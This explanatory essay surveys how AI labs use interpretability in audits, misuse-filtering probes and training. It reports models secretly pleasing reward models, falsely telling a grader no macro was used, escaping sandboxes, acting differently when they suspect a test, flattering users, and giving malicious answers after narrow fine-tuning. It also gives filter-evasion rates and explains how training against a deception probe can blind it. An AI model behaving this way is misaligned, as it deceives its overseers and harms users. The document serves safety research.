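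Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to the model that secretly tried to please reward models. AI agents with NLAs identified its objective in 12–15% of attempts without access to the data that had created it, while agents without NLAs succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help. An NLA trained on a later layer revealed individual habits but not the objective behind them. Even at a 15% success rate, a single audit would usually miss the objective, so NLAs are far more useful for finding leads than for establishing that a model is safe.

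The compute that NLAs require also limits them to audits. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, the NLA's reinforcement learning took 1.5 days on 16 GPUs, or 576 GPU-hours, which is modest for a large company. Using the NLA is the greater obstacle, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every token it explains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens and infeasible for every token of a production reinforcement learning run. Working more closely with the post-training team would not reduce the compute required.

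### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Claude Mythos Preview, which followed in April 2026, appeared even more aware of being tested than Opus 4.6, according to Transformer. Anthropic no longer relied on the model's own statements to measure this. According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, it examined activations for unspoken awareness, then suppressed the relevant representations to see whether the model's behaviour changed.

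NLAs also helped auditors interpret a case of cheating during training. The task forbade macros, which run a stored set of commands. The model used one anyway and added a variable to its script stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning. A careful reader of the script could have seen that the statement was false, so what the NLA added was white-box evidence about the motive, where its explanations are hardest to verify.

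Anthropic said it did not make Mythos Preview generally available because of the model's capabilities, particularly its skill at finding security flaws. In June, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same underlying model with different safeguards) described a similar gap between what the model knew and what it did. Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic released the model even though interpretability analyses indicated that it was aware of breaking the rules during these actions. If the analyses are right, better instructions about what is forbidden would not be enough to fix the problem.

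By the time of the September system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its assessment of alignment risk from "very low" to "low", after disclosing incidents in which Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later that month. In October the company wrote that "all recent system cards" included evidence from interpretability, so by then white-box analysis had become a normal part of the assessment.

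Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the company's latest models on 9 November. Both did very well in a behavioural test of more than 1,800 scenarios, run in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate a model from other systems. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

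Yet the 5.2 models also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which Anthropic said made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Part of the fall from 39% to 3.1% could therefore reflect better recognition of tests, and it's impossible to tell how much from the behavioural figures alone. Anthropic's wider assessment drew on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability. Three outside organizations, the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, tested the model before release. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the risk rating stayed at "low". Because the rating rests on so many sources of evidence, outsiders can't tell whether it would have been different without the white-box analysis.

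### A public goal for interpretability

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a goal that by 1 October 2026 its alignment assessments would use both interpretability and other techniques, with interpretability providing "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". The goal is now archived in Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026).

Anthropic was highly confident of meeting the other parts of the goal but only moderately confident of meeting the interpretability part. It warned that there might not be enough time to apply these techniques to new frontier models before release. An auditor has to train or adapt tools for each new model while the company prepares to launch it. The officer responsible for Anthropic's safety policy could allow temporary internal deployment before the audit was complete, provided the audit followed within a reasonable time.

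Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which contained the goal, gives an organizational reason for publishing such commitments. Many of them require people in different departments to coordinate "across reporting lines", and a public deadline pressures everyone to do so. Anthropic evidently saw the boundaries between departments as an obstacle that it could manage without merging the departments.

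On 19 October 2026 Anthropic retired the goal. It said that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, but that it had tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models less than it had intended. It was still considering which alignment goals would be most effective and did not set a replacement that day. The statement that interpretability appears in every recent system card shows that the analysis was carried out, but not whether the original standard was met, because a white-box result may only confirm what behavioural tests had found. The Russian answers and the unspoken suspicion of tests are better evidence that interpretability adds to behavioural testing.

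According to the same update, Claude for a time reviewed samples of post-training data and rewards for conflicts with its constitution, the document that sets out its intended character. This found nothing that existing reviews had missed, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely. Researchers had used the NLA to trace a strange behaviour in Opus 4.6 back to mistranslated training examples. A reviewer looking for conflicts with the constitution could easily miss such examples, because they don't obviously violate any principle.

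### Investigating real incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an alignment assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. It was also running without the cyber safeguards of the released models.

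In these incidents, the model had been told that the situation was artificial, but the consequences were real. In an audit, researchers usually have the opposite worry, that a model will behave well because it suspects the situation is artificial. To judge the model's alignment, investigators need to know whether it believed what it had been told, or noticed that the systems were real and continued anyway.

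A model's written reasoning can show whether it thought the systems were real if it discusses its situation. If it doesn't, probes or NLAs could in principle show whether the model represented the systems as real when it acted. Evidence from these tools would need independent support, since an invented explanation could make an honest mistake look reckless, or the reverse. Anthropic's public account does not show that white-box evidence decided any of the four cases. The use of interpretability is therefore much better documented in release audits than in incident investigations.

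Anthropic also signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, for an eight-week investigation that could be extended. Anthropic gave METR access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and let it interview employees, who could share confidential information. This gave the investigation a kind of independence that a separate internal team could not provide.

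### Release checks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have relied more on behavioural evidence in their release reports. For its GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, OpenAI used a monitor that read the model's written reasoning to look for deception. The monitor flagged 2.1% of answers from the reasoning version of GPT-5, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3. In its 2025 safety reports on Gemini, Google DeepMind tested whether the models had the stealth and understanding of their own situation needed to undermine human control. Such tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, which makes its hidden intentions less important for now, but they become less reassuring as models improve.

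A faulty OpenAI release shows how behavioural checks worked in practice. On 25 April 2025 the company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

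This was an update to an existing product. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* points out that OpenAI had made five major updates since GPT-4o's launch. Before release, candidates went through safety tests, hands-on trials by experts, and automated evaluations of abilities such as mathematics and coding. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, offering the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. All of these checks examined what the model wrote or how people responded to it.

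None of the pre-release evaluations specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had told its expert testers to concentrate on tone and style, and some of them said that the model seemed slightly "off". But users in the A/B test liked the model, and OpenAI released it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI later blamed relying too heavily on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training. The new reward had weakened the influence of other reward models that had kept sycophancy under control.

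The A/B test therefore had much the same blind spot as the training. People tend to approve of answers that flatter them, so a model trained on their approval was likely to do well in a test that measured approval. A white-box check might have provided a more independent signal, but it was hardly necessary, because the behaviour was obvious in conversation and a simple behavioural test for sycophancy could have measured it. The company also had the testers' unease as evidence before the launch.

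OpenAI promised to strengthen its review process, include ChatGPT users in tests and be more open about known limitations. Closer ties between interpretability and post-training would not have been enough to correct the original decision, because someone also needed the authority to stop a release when a few experts had doubts but the usage figures looked good.

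## 2025–2026: activation probes in deployed misuse filters

In early 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic both announced that they were using probes, small classifiers that run on a model's activations, on user traffic. This makes probes the clearest case of a white-box method in a deployed product. Compute per token matters far more for a misuse filter than for a release audit, because the filter has to check every request users send after launch, while the audit covers a limited set of conversations. Probes use little enough compute to run at that scale.

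### What it costs to read activations

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation and decides whether it is harmful. Running a language model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so a classifier with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. A linear probe also multiplies and adds once per weight, but it has only one weight for each activation. If a layer has 8,192 activations, the probe needs about 16,000 operations per token, a millionth as many. The probe can be this small because the chatbot has already computed the activations to answer, whereas the classifier has to start from the text.

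Probes that read several layers need more compute, but still very little. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 would need 8 billion, about 21,000 times as many.

A probe usually makes more mistakes than a good classifier, so both companies combine the two in a cascade. The probe screens everything, and the larger classifier examines only what the probe passes on. If the probe costs $C_p$ per token, the classifier costs $C_c$, and the probe passes on a fraction $f$ of the traffic, the average cost is

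$$C_p + f\,C_c$$

Anthropic's probe forwarded about 5.5% of real traffic. At that rate, filtering with the 8-billion-parameter classifier above would take an average of about 880 million operations per token, an eighteenth of the compute needed to run the classifier on everything. The classifier would still account for nearly all of these operations.

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one uses some computation but does not cause a refusal. Missed attacks are more serious because they never reach the classifier.

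### Anthropic's cheaper classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier Anthropic filter that used separate language models to screen requests and answers. Anthropic reports that the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more compute and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested ways to reuse what the guarded model had already computed. They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons. The best probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer did better, roughly matching a classifier a quarter of the model's size. As the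 first stage of a cascade, either method reduced the computation needed more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But the test attacks had been aimed at other classifiers, and the researchers said the new ones would have to be tested against attackers who targeted them before deployment.

The 2026 system went through such tests. Its probe reads all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 while the model writes. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the request and the answer together, and the system combines the two scores:

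$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests, because the labels describe whole exchanges while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with a harmless paragraph, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for rating that paragraph correctly. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted the error at each position $t$ by

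$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score. With averaged scores of −3, 0 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95. Training then concentrates on the position that looks most harmful and almost ignores the harmless opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident false alarm.

The probe and the classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Together, they let through fewer attacks than either did alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the safeguards).

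The table compares four systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that drew sufficiently detailed harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design: separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
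| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The probe's clearest benefit is that it lowers cost. The final system costs an eighth as much as the cascade without a probe, and Anthropic estimates that it would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. It refuses at least as many requests as that cascade. Anthropic advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but this is relative to the 0.38% reported for the first system in 2025, and the researchers' own version of that older design refused only 0.073% of requests.

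The evidence that the final system is harder to break is also limited. Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability. No attack got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model's. But at the rate for the cascade without a probe, the expected number of vulnerabilities from that many attempts would be only 1.7, so the difference could easily be chance.

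### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

In a 2025 comparison with SAEs, Google DeepMind's researchers found linear probes almost perfect at detecting harmful requests, but detection was harder in real traffic. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 3,175 training examples all came from short prompts or conversations, while Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. A simple linear probe missed 99% of attacks placed inside long prompts.

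The cause was that the probe averaged its scores over all the tokens in a prompt. Suppose that 20 tokens of a harmful request score 10 each and all other tokens score −1. In a 50-token prompt the average is 3.4, which is easy to flag. In a 900,000-token prompt it is −0.9998, almost the same as the −1 that a harmless prompt would score.

An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but it still averages them, and it missed 88% of the long attacks. The researchers then tried MultiMax, which uses only the highest-scoring tokens. This prevents the other tokens from diluting the score but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold, and these errors were independent, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would trigger the filter.

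The design they selected for further experiments requires several neighbouring tokens to look harmful. It slides a ten-token window along the prompt, takes a weighted average inside each window and keeps the highest result:

$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j s_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}$$

Here $s_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $a_j$ is the weight the probe learned to give it. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at ones similar to MultiMax.

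The last column of the table combines errors on nine test sets. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and false alarms would annoy many legitimate users.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average score | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
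| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Sliding-window probe (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final probe | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but took 22 times as much compute. The new designs worked nearly as well without any long training examples.

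Kramár and colleagues estimate that their selected probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash is more accurate under the weighting in the table, but when the researchers counted missed attacks a fifth as much, the probe's error was 0.88% and Flash's was 1.32%.

They also combined the probe with Flash, in a slightly different way from Anthropic. Their cascade uses the probe's classification when its score is very high or very low, and Flash's otherwise. It made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges were wide.

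None of these filters was secure against a determined attacker. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, and Flash missed 21%. When attacks were spread over several turns of conversation, the probe missed 26% and Flash missed 14%. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter.

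### What runs on user traffic

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind write that their findings "informed the successful deployment of misuse mitigation probes in user-facing instances of Gemini", and elsewhere say the probes target cyberattacks. They do not name the products, describe the probe design in use, or report a refusal rate on live traffic. The error rates above are therefore for research probes, and the deployed probes may have different ones.

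Cunningham, Wei and colleagues ran a trial on Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's summary calls it "one month of deployment", but the researchers call it a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real requests without acting on them. The refusal rate of 0.05% is therefore best understood as the share of requests the filter would have blocked.

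The first clear statement of live use came with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Carlini, Lucas and colleagues announced new probes to help Anthropic's Safeguards team find and respond to cyber misuse. Cyber Security News put the number of probes at six, and Fortune (2026) said they flagged potential misuse in real time. Blocking was less certain then, since Carlini and colleagues said only that Anthropic "may institute real-time intervention".

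Later accounts suggest that probes became a regular part of Anthropic's cyber safeguards. *Section 3*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes probes that monitor three categories of cyber activity. The security company NeuralTrust reports that by the release of Claude Opus 5 in July, a probe screened all traffic and passed suspicious conversations to a language-model classifier, and the system blocked some kinds of requests.

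OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter, but there is no comparable public evidence that the filter uses activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the first stage as "a fast, topical classifier model" that checks whether content relates to biology. That description doesn't rule out a probe, and OpenAI researcher Dan Mossing co-wrote a 2025 paper on using SAEs to monitor activations.

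### Who built the filters

At Google, interpretability researchers designed the probes and a different group put them into the product. Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah advised the project. According to Kramár and colleagues, the attention probe first appeared in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which Nanda wrote with Joshua Engels and others. Kramár and colleagues thank a Google group called Gemini Introspection for collaborating on the production work. None of the 15 people they name from that effort is an author of their paper.

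Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers paper gives its authors' affiliation as the Safeguards Research Team. The 2026 paper lists contributions by task and names no teams, but many of the same people worked on it, including Mrinank Sharma, Jerry Wei and Ethan Perez. Fourteen of its 29 authors worked on infrastructure for the probes and classifiers. Jan Leike and Jared Kaplan gave high-level guidance.

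This was mainly a safeguards project, but it drew on interpretability research and staff with experience in it. Hoagy Cunningham, who led the probe methodology, had earlier been lead author of one of the first papers on SAEs in language models. In 2024 Sharma and Perez had worked with the interpretability researchers Trenton Bricken and Tom Henighan on using SAE features to detect biology-related misuse. That study also tested ordinary probes. It found that probes work better when they always read the same token position, and Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used this finding. Anthropic says the probes build "on our interpretability research", though the deployed ones use no SAE features.

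### Handing over a probe

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues say they kept their detectors out of the main model's training because teaching Claude itself to classify misuse could have side effects on its other abilities, make the filter harder to patch and complicate an already complex training process. A probe avoids all three problems because it reads a finished model's activations without changing its weights.

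This also lets researchers work without the training software, so the post-training team only has to supply the model. Kramár and colleagues saved one layer's activations to disk, then trained and compared probes on much smaller computers than a production Gemini model needs. Anthropic's probes read many layers, whose activations would take far more storage, so its researchers regenerated them while training the probes.

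Cooperating with the engineers who run the model for users is harder. Their software has to pass activations to the probe during each conversation, send some conversations to the classifier and act on the result in time. This is probably why infrastructure engineers make up a large share of the people credited at both companies. Interpretability and post-training teams can be organizationally separate without delaying this work, but a similar separation between interpretability and the serving engineers would seriously hinder it.

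A company can change a deployed filter without retraining the model. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1, the version for general use, more safeguards than Mythos 5.1, as it had done with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. For Opus 5, it kept Fable 5's cyber safeguards but allowed all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Probes reached deployed misuse filters only in 2026, although Anthropic's RLHF researchers had tested an activation filter in 2022. The ease of the handover does not explain this delay. By 2025 the company had a safeguards team with a working classifier and a strong reason to lower its running costs. That team could compare a probe directly with the system it would replace, which interpretability researchers working on SAEs had rarely been able to do.

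## 2025–2026: model internals as a training tool

A deployed probe doesn't change the model's weights. Using activations to change how a model trains is harder, but researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic's fellowship programme all published ways to do it in 2025. They tested most of these methods on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly in general. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions.

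### OpenAI's persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues investigated why this happens in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 requests in each of eight subjects, such as health and car maintenance, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any one subject made it broadly misaligned. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, it answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Reinforcement learning that rewarded bad advice had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model.

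The team then looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features, trained on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked out the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. They steered the model with each feature and kept the ten that changed its behaviour most without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent. The strongest, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that this suppression worked better for models fine-tuned on insecure code than for those fine-tuned on bad legal information.

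Wang and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns many characters in pretraining, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens an unpleasant character because doing so makes those answers more likely, and the character's other habits then appear too. A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that training a model on bad advice also weakens a feature associated with its normal role as an assistant. Restoring that feature brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1% in every misaligned model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*.

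A post-training team could use the toxic persona feature as an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, but the tests detected no misalignment until 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad. The SAE was useful because Wang and colleagues did not know what to look for, and they say they made faster progress with it than with simpler methods.

OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, which made it misaligned. They then fine-tuned it on 120 examples of secure code, without using the model's internals, and almost no misaligned answers remained. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, even though the misalignment came from code. OpenAI's publications propose an early warning system for training but don't report that the company has used one on a released model.

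### Persona vectors

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and three colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as evil, sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to find one. The model answers the same questions twice, once under instructions to be evil and once under instructions to be helpful. Another language model checks that the answers fit the instructions. For the $N$ questions that pass, the researchers average the activations over each answer's tokens and subtract:

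$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{+}(q_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{-}(q_i)$$

Here $h_{+}(q_i)$ is the average for the evil answer to question $q_i$ and $h_{-}(q_i)$ the average for the helpful one. If the evil answers average $(0.9,\ 0.3,\ 0.5)$ and the helpful ones $(0.1,\ 0.3,\ 0.1)$, the persona vector is $(0.8,\ 0,\ 0.4)$.

Developers can subtract this vector while the finished model is running. Preventative steering instead adds it during fine-tuning, replacing $h$ with $h + \alpha e$, and stops adding it afterwards. Suppose the model would fit some bad training data best if its activations moved one unit along $e$. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they produce that shift. If steering already supplies it, fitting the data does not require the weights to change in that direction, so the model does not keep the trait when the steering stops.

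Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, tested the method on a more ordinary problem. They taught Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 1,000 facts about events after its training ended. Learning unfamiliar facts may also make a model more likely to make things up. Normal fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from 6% to 93% but increased hallucination. Preventative steering brought hallucination back to its original level and left accuracy at 79%. Subtracting the vector from the finished model reduced hallucination by the same amount, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering also preserved the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

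However, that test does not cover safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues repeated the method on three open models in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) and measured how often the models complied with the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test. The table compares fine-tuning without steering to fine-tuning with the strongest steering they tried.

| Training data | Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strongest steering | Trait remaining after strongest steering |
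|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Hallucination | Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-7B | 20% | 14% | 59.8% |
| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 8.2% | 11.9% | 27.9% |
| Sycophancy | Qwen2.5-14B | 48% | 48% | 76.4% |

Steering against hallucination changed the models' refusals far more than their hallucinations. Most of these changes improved safety, perhaps because fine-tuning on the hallucination data had weakened refusals and steering partly undid this. But compliance rose slightly for Llama with the sycophancy data, and different safety tests sometimes moved in opposite directions. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once. They also steered a single layer, while Chen and Arditi steered every layer, which may be why Tang and colleagues found the traits harder to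 suppress. A post-training team would still have to repeat its safety tests after using the method.

Reinforcement learning is a bigger difficulty. Kaczér and colleagues found that preventative steering worked very well against emergent misalignment in supervised fine-tuning, but in reinforcement learning it could stop the model from learning the task at all. This may be because the model learns from its own answers, and a model steered towards evil seldom writes one worth rewarding. Companies use reinforcement learning for a large part of their released models' training, so the method would cover only some of their post-training.

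Developers could also use persona vectors to find the worst examples in their data before training. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far different training data moved a model along the persona vector for evil. Data that moved it further led to more evil behaviour after fine-tuning, and answers written in an evil character moved it much further than merely incorrect advice did.

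Chen and Arditi did their follow-up in the Anthropic Fellows Program, where Anthropic interpretability researcher Jack Lindsey mentored them. They experimented on an open model, so they did not need Claude or Anthropic's training software. Neither they nor the researchers who later tested the method report that Anthropic has used it to train a released Claude model.

### Removing or blocking a concept

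Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deletes an unwanted concept from the activations while the model trains. If $d$ is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, the procedure replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

With $h = (0.8,\ 0.2,\ 0.4)$ and $d = (0.6,\ 0,\ 0.8)$, the product $h \cdot d$ is 0.8, and $h'$ is $(0.32,\ 0.2,\ -0.24)$, which has no component along $d$. Because the procedure deletes the concept, making it stronger can't reduce the training error, and the algorithm has to fit the data in some other way. The developers stop deleting the concept once training ends.

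Samuel Marks of Anthropic co-wrote the 2025 CAFT paper with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and three others. In the paper's test on emergent misalignment, CAFT reduced misaligned answers about tenfold without changing the training data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later listed CAFT among notable research but mentioned no released model trained with it.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, used a penalty instead of deleting the concept. They found 20 SAE features that could both cause and repair misalignment in Llama-3.1-8B, then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while a frozen copy of the original processed the same text. For the features that misalignment strengthens, the loss was

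$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\big(0,\ z_k - z_k^{\text{original}}\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss and $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$. If a feature's activity rises from 0.3 to 0.8, it adds 0.25 to the sum. If it falls, it adds nothing. A mirror-image penalty covers features that misalignment weakens.

Averaged over six subjects, this cut emergent misalignment by 93%. Incoherent answers increased by 2.7 percentage points, and the model's performance on its training task fell by 4%. But when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even under a strong penalty. It also returned when they froze all the layers after the one with the penalty. The original 20 features no longer fully explained it, because other directions in the same layer could now produce the behaviour. Adding the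 new features to the penalty kept misalignment lower.

### Training software and better data

All these methods face the two obstacles that Google DeepMind's team had named. They require changes to standard training software, and they compete with the alternative of using better data.

The software obstacle is mostly engineering work. Preventative steering takes negligible computation, about 10,000 additions per token for a layer with 10,000 activations. But someone has to modify code that many people rely on, find the vector again as the model changes, and make sure the intervention does not interfere with the rest of the run. Reinforcement learning systems often use one program to write answers and another to update the weights, so steering would have to work identically in both. BLOCK-EM would be harder to add, since it runs an SAE and a second copy of the model at every step. An interpretability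 team can't make these changes to a production run without the people responsible for it.

Better data needs none of this, and it often works well. Kaczér and colleagues compared preventative steering with several alternatives, including mixing ordinary safe examples into the harmful fine-tuning data. Random safe examples helped only moderately and made answers less coherent. The researchers therefore scored each safe example $d$ by

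$$s_d = \frac{\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon}$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how unlikely the example's answer is under a model, $\bar{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is its average over several deliberately misaligned models, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. If the aligned model's loss is 1.0 and the misaligned models average 1.5, the score is about 0.5. An aligned model is much more likely than a misaligned one to write the answers in high-scoring examples. Many of these examples were refusals, and training on them made the model answer ordinary questions oddly, so the researchers removed them.

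This gave the best overall results of any method they tried and used only the probabilities that models assigned to text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM offered a better trade-off than preventative steering and several other methods, but they did not compare it with selected data. BLOCK-EM may therefore be the best white-box method but still not justify changing the training software.

Other simple methods are also strong baselines. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant" to the training prompts and remove it afterwards. It works on the same principle as preventative steering, because the instruction already accounts for the bad behaviour, but it only requires changing the prompts. Kaczér and colleagues found that it worked well on a 32-billion-parameter model but less well on a 7-billion-parameter one. According to *Overtrained,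 Not Misaligned* (2026), developers can sometimes avoid misalignment by stopping training early. In the runs that became misaligned, models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared, but only 75% in one run.

Model internals can also help improve training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined Dolci, an open collection of preferred and rejected answers, before training Llama-3.1-8B on it. They ran an SAE over both answers in each pair and grouped features that tended to occur together. They predicted that training would strengthen the groups that were more active in the preferred answers. These predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in how feature groups changed after training, but only 58% when made separately for particular kinds of prompt.

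The analysis showed that some preferred answers in Dolci complied with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a safety test. A post-training team could delete such examples without knowing what an SAE is. Bhalla and colleagues also tried using internals during training to undo the preference for emojis, tables and bold text that models learn from Dolci. Removing individual tokens from the training data and subtracting a feature's score from the reward worked best, though the results varied considerably with the classifier used. Filtering data was therefore competitive with changing the training algorithm.

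### The case for keeping detectors out of training

A more fundamental objection is that training against a detector can make it unreliable. Suppose a probe detects deceptive answers and developers subtract its score from the reward. The model can increase its reward either by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the probe misses, and the training algorithm rewards both equally. If the second is easier to learn, the developers end up with a deceptive model and a probe that doesn't detect the deception. This is worse than having no probe, because they may trust it.

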